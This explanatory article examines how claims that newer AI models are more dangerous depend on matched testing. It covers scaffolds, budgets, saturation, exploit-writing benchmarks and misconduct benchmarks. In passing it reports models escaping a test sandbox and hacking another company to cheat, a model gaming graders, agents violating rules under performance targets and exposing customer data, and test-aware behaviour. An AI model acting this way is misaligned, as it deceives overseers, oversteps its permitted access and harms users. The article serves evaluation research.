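# Claims that a newer AI system is more dangerous than an earlier one when the two were not tested alike

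## What the claim asserts and which measurement is missing

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". An eval, or evaluation, is a set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The opposite claim, that a new model is more dangerous than an older one, often rests on eval scores too. Supporting it directly requires a score for each model from the same test, taken in the same way. Often nobody has a usable baseline, which is the older model's score.

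### Four meanings of "more dangerous"

People use "more dangerous" to mean at least four different things. Some mean capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Others mean propensity, which is how often a model does something harmful of its own accord in a given setting, such as deleting files it had no permission to touch. A third meaning is that the model has weaker safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that stand between its capability and its harmful use. Others mean that more harm will follow in the world. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this last sense from the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

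Capability, misaligned behaviour (conduct that developers and users did not intend) and safeguards can change separately. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it found the model broadly more capable than its earlier models. The overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as in the predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, though some kinds had increased. Safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, and that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who calls Mythos 5.2 the more dangerous of the two is talking about safeguards, since the underlying capability is identical.

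Anthropic's remark about safety mostly concerns propensity and safeguards. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, whether by answering harmful requests or by doing harm that nobody asked for. Tests of specific capabilities are not included. A developer can therefore truthfully call a model both safer and more dangerous than its predecessor, based on different tests.

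Much of the public argument concerns capability, and the step from capability to harm is a long one. For deliberate misuse, a rough model is a product of four numbers:

expected harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed × damage per success

A capability test mainly helps estimate what share of the attempts that get past a model's safeguards will succeed. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts with an older model. Half get past the safeguards and 10% of those succeed, which gives 50 successes. The attackers also make 1,000 attempts with a newer model. Only 5% get past its safeguards and 30% of those succeed, which gives 15 successes. The newer model is three times as capable on this measure but causes less than a third of the harm, if each success does equal damage. A model with no new skills can also do more harm than the last one because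 more people have access to it.

The success share depends on who is using the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A state laboratory may already have the staff, money and materials and lack only the advice a model gives, while a novice with the same advice still lacks everything else. Musheno cites two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't settle the matter for later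 ones, but it shows that a large gain in writing protocols need not carry over to laboratory work.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, researchers at Epoch AI similarly concluded that developers' tests are not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, because the tests arguably leave out physical bottlenecks. Epoch AI nevertheless thought the results made the risk plausible, and judged Anthropic largely justified in tightening its precautions. Weak evidence of harm can still be a reason for precautions, but it is misleading to report it as a measurement of harm. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve actual harm.

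Capability and propensity can also each make the other more dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. They had then broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A model with the same propensity but less capability might never have escaped. Comparing models on only one of the two would miss part of that danger.

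### How the baseline goes missing

Sometimes the older model was never given the test, because developers often write tests in response to a recent model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that when staff find a way that a model fails, they often build a fixed set of tasks around that failure and then track it across model generations. A model that predates the test has no result unless someone later runs the test on it. Outsiders may be unable to do this once the developer has withdrawn the model from service.

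A critic may also want a comparison with something other than an older model. After Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap in scores", Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the company had given no comparison with existing automated security tools, according to the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*.

Perhaps more often, the older model was given the same test under different conditions. Test conditions are everything except the model, including the tools, the number of attempts, the prompts, whether the safeguards are on, the scoring, and the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They also include the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In Terminal-Bench, for example, models carry out tasks at a computer's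 command line. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page gives results for combinations of model and scaffold because the scaffold can change performance.

Evaluators also differ in elicitation, which is how hard they try to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or further training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes large recent gains on complex reasoning tasks to letting models use more computing power before they answer. A newer model therefore tends to have both a larger computing budget and better training, and a single score doesn't separate their effects. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned that results can also shift with the order of the answer options or with a change from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

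Revising a test has the same effect. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench reset the limits on time, processors and memory, repaired faulty tasks and removed those that had become too easy. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that they removed eight of the 74 tasks and revised 20, leaving 66. These repairs are sensible, and the new version produces fewer timeouts and errors. But scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 come from different tests.

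Even when the test conditions match, a baseline is of little use if it is at the bottom or top of the scale. An older model that fails all 20 attempts at a task may still have the ability, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all 20 about 12% of the time. If the older model scored 96%, the newer one can gain at most four points, however much better it is. A test is called saturated when the strongest models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

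Saturation affects actual safety decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines one such decision in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*: Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated by then, and the company based the judgement primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff. The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test, but the older model has not taken that test, so the two models have again not been tested alike.

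Even when budgets and scaffolds are matched, a newer model may recognise a test that an older one took for real work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal states for signs that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Strong signs of this appeared in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The direction of the resulting error is uncertain, because models that recognise a test don't necessarily behave better in it. OpenAI found, to its surprise, that models prone to reasoning about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

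### Splitting the observed gap

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes reading AI evaluations as one reads any experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. When somebody compares a new model's score with an old model's score from other conditions, the measurement is a difference between two pairs, each made up of a model and its conditions. The claim is usually about the models alone. One line of arithmetic connects the two:

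observed gap = gap under the same conditions + effect of the changed conditions on the old model

Write O₁ for the old model's score under its original conditions, N₂ for the new model's score under the new conditions, and O₂ for the score the old model would get under the new conditions. Then

N₂ − O₁ = (N₂ − O₂) + (O₂ − O₁)

This is true for any values because O₂ cancels. Evaluators have published N₂ and O₁, but the claim about the models concerns N₂ − O₂, and nobody has measured O₂.

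An invented case makes this concrete. An old model scored 20% on a hacking test with a budget of 1 million tokens. A new model scores 50% with 10 million. The observed gap is 30 points. If the old model would have reached 35% with 10 million tokens, then 15 of those points separate the models and the other 15 come from the budget. Other values of the missing score divide the same 30 points differently:

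| Old model's score with 10 million tokens | Gap between the models | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 points | 0 points |
| 35% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 30 points |
| 55% | −5 points | 35 points |

A comparison doesn't always require the old model's exact score. The new model is more capable on this test if the old one would have scored below 50%, and there may be good grounds for believing that even when nobody knows whether it would have scored 25% or 40%. A claim about the size of the increase needs much more evidence than a claim about its direction.

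The answer also depends on the conditions of the comparison. Suppose the new model would score only 25% with 1 million tokens. The gap between the two models would then be five points on the small budget and 15 on the large one. Both figures are correct, and the gap is wider on the large budget because the new model makes better use of extra tokens. The larger budget is more relevant to concerns about well-funded attackers, and the smaller one to concerns about casual misuse.

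Changing the test conditions can change a score considerably. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources, with the same scaffold and tasks. The score rose by six percentage points from the strictest setting, which enforced each task's specified limits exactly, to the loosest, which had no cap. Because the model was the same throughout, the whole difference came from the conditions.

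Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, while the score moved only within the range of noise. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost four points as the model began to solve tasks by methods that the tighter limits ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. When the engineers repeated the main experiment on other Anthropic models, the effect went in the same direction but differed in size, so one can't simply subtract a correction measured on one model from another's score.

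Chance also affects scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a version of SWE-bench with three models and two scaffolds. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Variation of that size could explain a gap of three points but would not explain a gap of 15. Anthropic advises treating leaderboard differences below three points with scepticism until the test configurations are documented and matched.

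The most direct way to get the missing score, O₂, is to run the older model on the newer test. Where that is impossible, statisticians can estimate it from models that were run on both tests, and so place all the models on one scale. Forecasters can instead extend the trend of earlier models and check whether the new one lies above it, although the baseline is then an expected score rather than a particular model's. Human performance can also serve as a shared baseline if the people who did the tasks worked under comparable conditions. Counts of incidents and of discovered software vulnerabilities are closer to measuring real-world harm, but they also rise when more people use a model or search harder for problems. Developers who have none of this evidence, or who don't trust it, rely on the judgement of their own staff.

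## Running the earlier model on the newer test

Retrospective re-testing means running an older model on a test, or under conditions, that evaluators introduced after they first assessed it. It supplies the missing score, O₂. This score is the most direct evidence of whether one model is more capable than another, but a re-test can go wrong at several steps.

### The steps of a re-test

An evaluator first has to recover the old model, and a product name may not be enough to identify it. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and two checkpoints can differ a lot in skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that evaluators tested both an early internal checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5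 in cyber skills, so some people who saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were right about the version they had results for.

The evaluator then fixes the conditions. Using the same tasks and grader is easy enough, but models use time, money and tokens at different rates, so equalising one of these leaves the others unequal. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave every model 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They rejected a time limit because it penalises a model whose provider is slow that day, and a spending limit because prices per token differ by a factor of ten. With equal turns, costs still differed widely. An average attempt cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $30 with Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about seven attempts with Opus 4.7 for each one with Mythos Preview.

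Deciding how to elicit the models' abilities is harder. The evaluator can give both models the same prompt and scaffold, or give each model the best set-up anyone has found for it. Using the same set-up isolates the effect of changing the model. Using the best set-up for each is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the comparison is only fair if people have worked as hard on the old model's set-up as on the new one's. They rarely have, because developers put their effort into the model they are about to release.

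The same help can also have opposite effects on two models. One variant of ExploitBench sent models reminders during an attempt, for instance to submit partial work or to carry on after stopping early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage of attack on 22 software flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 flaws to 8, though connection failures that ended attempts early also tripled.

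Each model then needs several attempts at each task. If the evaluator counts only the best attempt, both models need the same number. A model that succeeds a third of the time has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and about a 98% chance in ten. Unequal numbers of attempts don't bias the average success rate, although the average is less precise for the model with fewer attempts.

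Finally, the evaluator should compare the models task by task, because some tasks are hard for everyone and that variation has nothing to do with the difference between the models. Suppose each model tries n tasks once. Let b be the number that only the new model solves and c the number that only the old model solves. Then

difference in success rate = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

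Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, cancel out of the difference. A 95% interval runs about two standard errors either side.

### ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-bench

An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software should prevent, such as running an intruder's code. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was most worried about the model's skill at writing exploits. No public test of that skill was hard enough to measure the model, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). These Anthropic researchers had shown the model's ability by having it attack previously unknown flaws. Two harder tests appeared in May, and in both, other models were run on the same tasks.

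*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities, all since repaired: 520 in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each one, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a secret string from a protected location. To count as a success, the exploit must also have used the intended flaw, as judged by an AI. In the main runs, standard defences and the developers' misuse filters were switched off, and each model made one attempt per task.

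| Model | Successes by the intended flaw | Secrets retrieved by any route | Intended successes that survived standard defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's leading model before Mythos Preview, so its 15 solved tasks and Mythos Preview's 157 give the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two generations. The difference is 142 tasks, or 15.8 percentage points. The totals don't show how many of the 15 Mythos Preview also solved, but this hardly affects the result. Even if it failed all 15, the formula above gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 18.5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

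The size of the advantage depends on which successes are counted. Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6 when only the intended flaw counted, and about six times as often when any route did. Wang and colleagues prefer the narrower count because it gives a controlled comparison, and because a model may happen to find an easier flaw or already have information about one in an old version of the software. For a claim about danger, the broader count is arguably better, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

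The percentages also depend on how many of the flaws can be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI privately that they think 60–70% can be, with defences off. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved 27% of the possible tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks. Counting only the possible tasks widens its lead over Opus 4.6 to 24 percentage points but doesn't change the ratio between their scores.

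The test conditions differed slightly. Cheng and colleagues report that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues specify that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The latter account is more detailed and probably the one to rely on. Nobody has published a run of Opus 4.6 with the same file, so we don't know how much of the 142 is due to the prompt. A longer test would have shown a larger gap between the models. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

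Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Only a Claude-based judge scored those trials, whereas two different judges reviewed the other models' successes and people settled disagreements. In a check against human experts, the Claude-based judge was right in 56 of 58 cases, and in both errors it gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw. That error rate would barely affect a tenfold difference, and it applied to both Anthropic models.

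The comparison between the two OpenAI models is smaller but in some ways better controlled. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ran with the same scaffold version, reasoning setting and prompt. GPT-5.4 succeeded at 54 tasks and GPT-5.5 at 120. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, so its score understates its capability, but even if it had succeeded at all 36, its total would have been only 90. A bound like this can establish the direction of a difference without an estimate of how large each distortion was.

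ExploitBench is much smaller, with 41 flaws in V8, but it leaves the browser engine's defences on and records partial progress. Lee and Brumley divide an attack into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each one without an AI judge. The model receives the patch that repairs the flaw, so the test measures the ability to exploit a known flaw, not the ability to find one.

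With three attempts per flaw in each variant, Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws without reminders and on 16 with them. Cheng and colleagues report 21, which counts the best of all six attempts per flaw and so estimates what the model can do given several chances. None of the eight publicly available models reached full code execution in either variant. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw in Lee and Brumley's paper, and on two in the later leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues describe, but only with OpenAI's own scaffold in place of the common one.

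A pass-or-fail score would have given all eight of those models zero, and a reader couldn't have told a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The intermediate stages show where they stopped. In runs without reminders, Opus 4.7 gained some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attack, on 12 flaws, but it never got past the sandbox. Mythos Preview gained that control on 35 flaws and got past the sandbox on 21.

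Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Their paper includes Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not Opus 4.6. It therefore supports the claim that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models the public could use in May 2026. ExploitGym is the better source for comparing Mythos Preview with its immediate predecessor.

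SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside research fellows, tests whether a model can find a flaw in a smart contract and steal its funds in a simulation. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency under fixed rules. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026, the latest date covered by any tested model's training data, so no model could have read about the attacks in training. Given eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the runner-up.

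The dollar total is a weaker measure of skill than it seems. Suppose 11 contracts held $1 million each and the twelfth held $20 million. A model that exploited all 12 would take $31 million, and one that missed only the largest would take $11 million, so the first would look nearly three times as capable because of one contract. Something similar happened here, since Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit every contract. No other model exploited Makina, and only Opus 4.7 among the others exploited Truebit. The total has some value because money is closer to harm than a count of solved tasks is, but with 12 contracts, the number each model exploited should be reported too.

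### When conditions matter more than the model

A result in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview shows why scores from different set-ups should be compared with care. In one of the company's tests of AI research skill, a model must make a kernel (here, a small, performance-critical program) run as fast as possible. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a speed-up of 190× and Mythos Preview 399×. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427×.

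Changing the scaffold therefore raised the speed-up slightly more than changing the model did. Someone who saw only the 427 and the 399 could have concluded that the older model was better. With only the 190 and the 399, they could have concluded that a speed-up of this size was new in Mythos Preview, when the company could already get it from Opus 4.6 with different software. On Anthropic's scale, a 200× speed-up is equivalent to eight hours of work and 300× to 40 hours, so the scaffold alone took Opus 4.6 from below the eight-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark.

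Mythos Preview's score with the experimental scaffold is missing. If the scaffold helped it in the same proportion, it would score about 900×. If the scaffold only made up for a weakness that Mythos Preview no longer has, its score might hardly change. The reported scores are also the best of several runs, so they are sensitive to luck. With the standard scaffold, the still older Opus 4.5 scored 252×, higher than its successor.

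Software errors can also distort a comparison, even when no one chose a different set-up. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its software had been limiting models to a context (the text a model can work with at once) of 200,000 tokens, even models that could take in a million. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 again and published the corrected scores, which didn't change its earlier safety conclusions. If Opus 4.6 had no longer been available, Anthropic would have been comparing a model tested with its full context to one that might not have been.

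Anthropic also found grading errors on Cybench, a set of security puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. Its software had marked some successful answers as wrong, so the corrected scores of older models differ from those it had published. An evaluator that kept the old model's answers may not need access to the model to make such corrections. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles Anthropic used on all ten attempts, so the test can no longer measure further improvement. The older models had 30 attempts each, but this difference does not bias a comparison of average success rates.

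CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description of it. The system card gave Mythos Preview 83% and Opus 4.6 67%, but Epoch AI uses a later, corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which shrinks the gap from 16 points to nine. Epoch AI also suspects that the test is essentially saturated, because its instructions don't make clear that the model must trigger the particular flaw described, so the nine points may understate the real difference.

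An evaluator can reuse an old score when nothing about the test has changed. Anthropic ran three automated biology evaluations unchanged. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.574, against 0.483 for Opus 4.6. These gains are modest compared with the tenfold difference on ExploitGym. A general statement that Mythos Preview is "more dangerous" would hide that it can be far more capable than its predecessor at attacking software and only a little more capable at virology.

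### Tests that favour one of the models

Even a re-test under identical conditions can be unfair if one of the models helped to shape the test, as in Anthropic's Firefox 147 evaluation. Anthropic had worked with Firefox's developer, Mozilla, using Opus 4.6 to find flaws in the browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic wrote at the time that the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The company then built a formal test from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found. Each model made five attempts per category, 250 in all, against Firefox's JavaScript engine without some of the browser's other defences. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview dramatically outperformed both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

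This choice of material biases the result in two opposite directions. The test contains only flaws that Opus 4.6 was able to find, so the score can't show any advantage Mythos Preview has in finding harder ones. But Anthropic also built the test around a task on which it already knew Opus 4.6 did badly. Choosing a task that way tends to exaggerate the old model's weakness, because some of its original poor result may have been bad luck. Anthropic removed the effect of that luck by running Opus 4.6 again on the finished test, but a rerun doesn't make the chosen task representative of others.

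The 250 attempts also amount to far fewer independent cases, because nearly every successful run relied on the same two bugs, wherever the model had started. When Anthropic removed crashes from those two bugs, Mythos Preview remained ahead, and Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly improved. Anthropic's explanation, based on a few transcripts, is that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two best bugs and then wasted its effort failing to exploit them. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Mythos Preview's advantage looks real, but the number of distinct bugs exploited describes the evidence better than any figure calculated from the 250 attempts.

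Public tests can also favour the newer model through contamination. Once questions and solutions are on the internet, developers may collect them as training data, and a later model's training data is more likely to include them. If both models finished training before the test was published, neither has this advantage. The comparison is least fair when the test was published between the two training dates, because only the newer model could have been trained on it.

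This concern applies to both exploit tests because they use publicly known flaws. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that write-ups of their 41 flaws exist. Their grading software rearranges memory and runs each exploit again, so an exploit that relies on a memory address copied from a write-up fails. The software rejected 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. From the transcripts, they judge that models used general techniques, as a human expert would, rather than reciting known exploits, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. ExploitGym is partly protected because complete solutions to most of its tasks aren't widely available.

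An early remedy for older tests was the retro-holdout. Researchers write a new set of questions to match an existing public test as closely as possible in topic, style and difficulty, keep the new set private, and run each model on both. A model that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the private ones. In an invented example, the newer model scores 80% on the public set and 70% on the private set, while the older model scores 60% and 58%. The gap between the models is 20 points on the public set and 12 on the private set, which suggests that exposure to the public questions accounts for eight of the 20 points. The method depends on the two sets being equally difficult, which is hard to establish after the fact.

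Using unpublished tasks is simpler. External testers gave Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 rediscovered two of them and Mythos Preview four. Contamination can't explain the difference, but one problem with five insights is a very small sample, and the testers didn't have time to let Mythos Preview run all the experiments it might have needed. Outsiders also can't check the questions in a private test, so they have to trust whoever wrote them.

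Even under equal conditions, a test may reveal less of one model's ability than another's. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 had fewer than half as many successes as the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, against 67 for Opus 4.6, and because it stopped so early, the researchers ran it below its highest reasoning setting. They warn that a single set of instructions may favour one model. An instruction to keep trying might have raised Opus 4.7's score considerably, so these results do not justify a claim that it is less dangerous than Opus 4.6.

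More skilled models can also score well by cheating. In the tests of AI research skill, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in those tests before. It moved work outside the timed part of a program, and in a forecasting task it trained its model on the data that the grader would use. Anthropic excluded the affected runs and had people check every top score. A comparison between generations needs the same checks on both models, because a grader that was adequate for the older model may not detect cheating by the newer one.

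### When the old model is no longer available

Re-testing an earlier model requires its weights (the numbers that training produces) and software that can run them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A developer that keeps the weights can re-test the model internally, but an outside evaluator also needs the developer to run the model or grant access to it.

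Outsiders already depend on developers for some current models. Lee and Brumley could include Mythos Preview only under an agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic carried out the Claude runs. Epoch AI found complete public records of the ExploitBench runs for the other models it used, but for the April version of Mythos Preview it had only the average scores on the benchmark's website. An outsider needs complete transcripts to correct the grading later or look for signs that a model gave up early. Evaluators who expect a developer to withdraw a model can run it on the hardest new tests while it is still available, and keep every transcript and setting.

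Stored weights also leave out some of what determined how dangerous a model was in use, such as its safety filters. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit, 88% of them before the model had used any tools. A developer that reruns an old model from its weights years later can measure its capability, but also needs the original filters to learn what an ordinary user could have made it do.

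## Comparing misconduct and safeguards across generations

A more capable model may behave better or worse than a less capable one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which compared models of different sizes on tasks that tempted them to break rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke the rules in 10 of 80 runs where the smaller gpt-oss-20b had behaved, and the reverse happened in four. The larger model read its tools' code more closely, so it found more loopholes to exploit. Of two Alibaba Qwen3.6 models, the larger behaved better in 13 runs and worse in one. Re-testing capabilities therefore can't show whether a model has become more or less inclined to do harm.

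Safeguards also need a separate comparison, because they can differ even between users of the same product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

### Nine model families under pressure

Li and colleagues' test, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which a model works at a computer's command line and has a performance target to meet. In one, it must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it can edit the patients' records. Each scenario has one version that orders the model to reach the target and another that only mentions what depends on reaching it. Four AI judges, whose grades no person checked, grade each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counts as misconduct.

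The current version of the paper compares nine models with predecessors released in 2025, on the same scenarios:

| Family | Older and newer version | Older model's misconduct | Newer model's misconduct | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B, 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
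| Kimi K2 | 0905, 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| Minimax M | 2, 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max, 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0, 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, but this tally counts Claude's one-point change the same as Grok's 23-point change. Seven of the nine intervals include zero. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would produce. With nine comparisons, one interval might exclude zero by chance, but Grok's is far enough from zero that chance is an unlikely explanation. The GPT result is somewhat less certain and depends a little on the judges. Li and colleagues ignored each judge's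 verdicts on its own runs. Including GPT-5.5's verdicts on itself would have cleared three of its 17 violations and lowered its rate to 17.5%, still nearly three times GPT-5.1's rate.

The severity grades are more favourable to the newer models. For GLM, Minimax and Gemini, average severity fell by more than chance would explain, with GLM's dropping from 1.96 to 0.92. A newer model can therefore break the rules about as often as its predecessor but do less damage on average.

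### Separating restraint from inability

A model may also do no harm because it failed at the task. To account for this, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless task that requires similar work. A risky task counts towards a model's score only if the model completes the paired harmless task in all four attempts. The model then fails the risky task if it does harm in any of four attempts. Programs check whether harm occurred, for instance whether a fake password reached a server that should not have received it.

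The researchers ran each model in several scaffolds, so the unit of comparison is a combination of one task and one scaffold. They kept only the combinations that counted for both generations:

| Older and newer model | Combinations | Harm by the older model only | Harm by the newer model only | Harm by both | Share of runs harmful where both did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.8-27B | 812 | 310 | 5 | 388 | 96.1%, then 76.2% |
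| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 | 719 | 227 | 7 | 176 | 95.0%, then 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 812 | not reported | not reported | 465 | 93.6%, then 89.0% |

These counts imply that Opus 4.6 caused harm in 56% of its combinations and Opus 4.8 in 25%. The 719 combinations are not independent, because the same task appears under several scaffolds, but an imbalance of 227 to 7 is far too large for that to change the conclusion. Lack of skill doesn't explain the improvement. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, both models completed 92.0% of the twins, but Opus 4.6 caused harm in 52.8% of the risky tasks and Opus 4.8 in 20.9%. The GPT models improved much less, by about 7 to 10 percentage points depending on the scaffold.

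The test conditions differed in the simplest scaffold, where Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning and Opus 4.8 ran with it. When Feng and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 both ways, 27% of runs were harmful without reasoning and 23% with it, though another setting changed at the same time. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of the 36-point gap between the two models in the simplest scaffold.

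As with capability, the scaffold can affect misconduct more than the model's generation does. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in the simplest scaffold and on 77.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex instructs a model to keep working until it has solved the problem. In one Codex run, another model, Kimi K3, recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but went ahead, citing the instruction to work autonomously.

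### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

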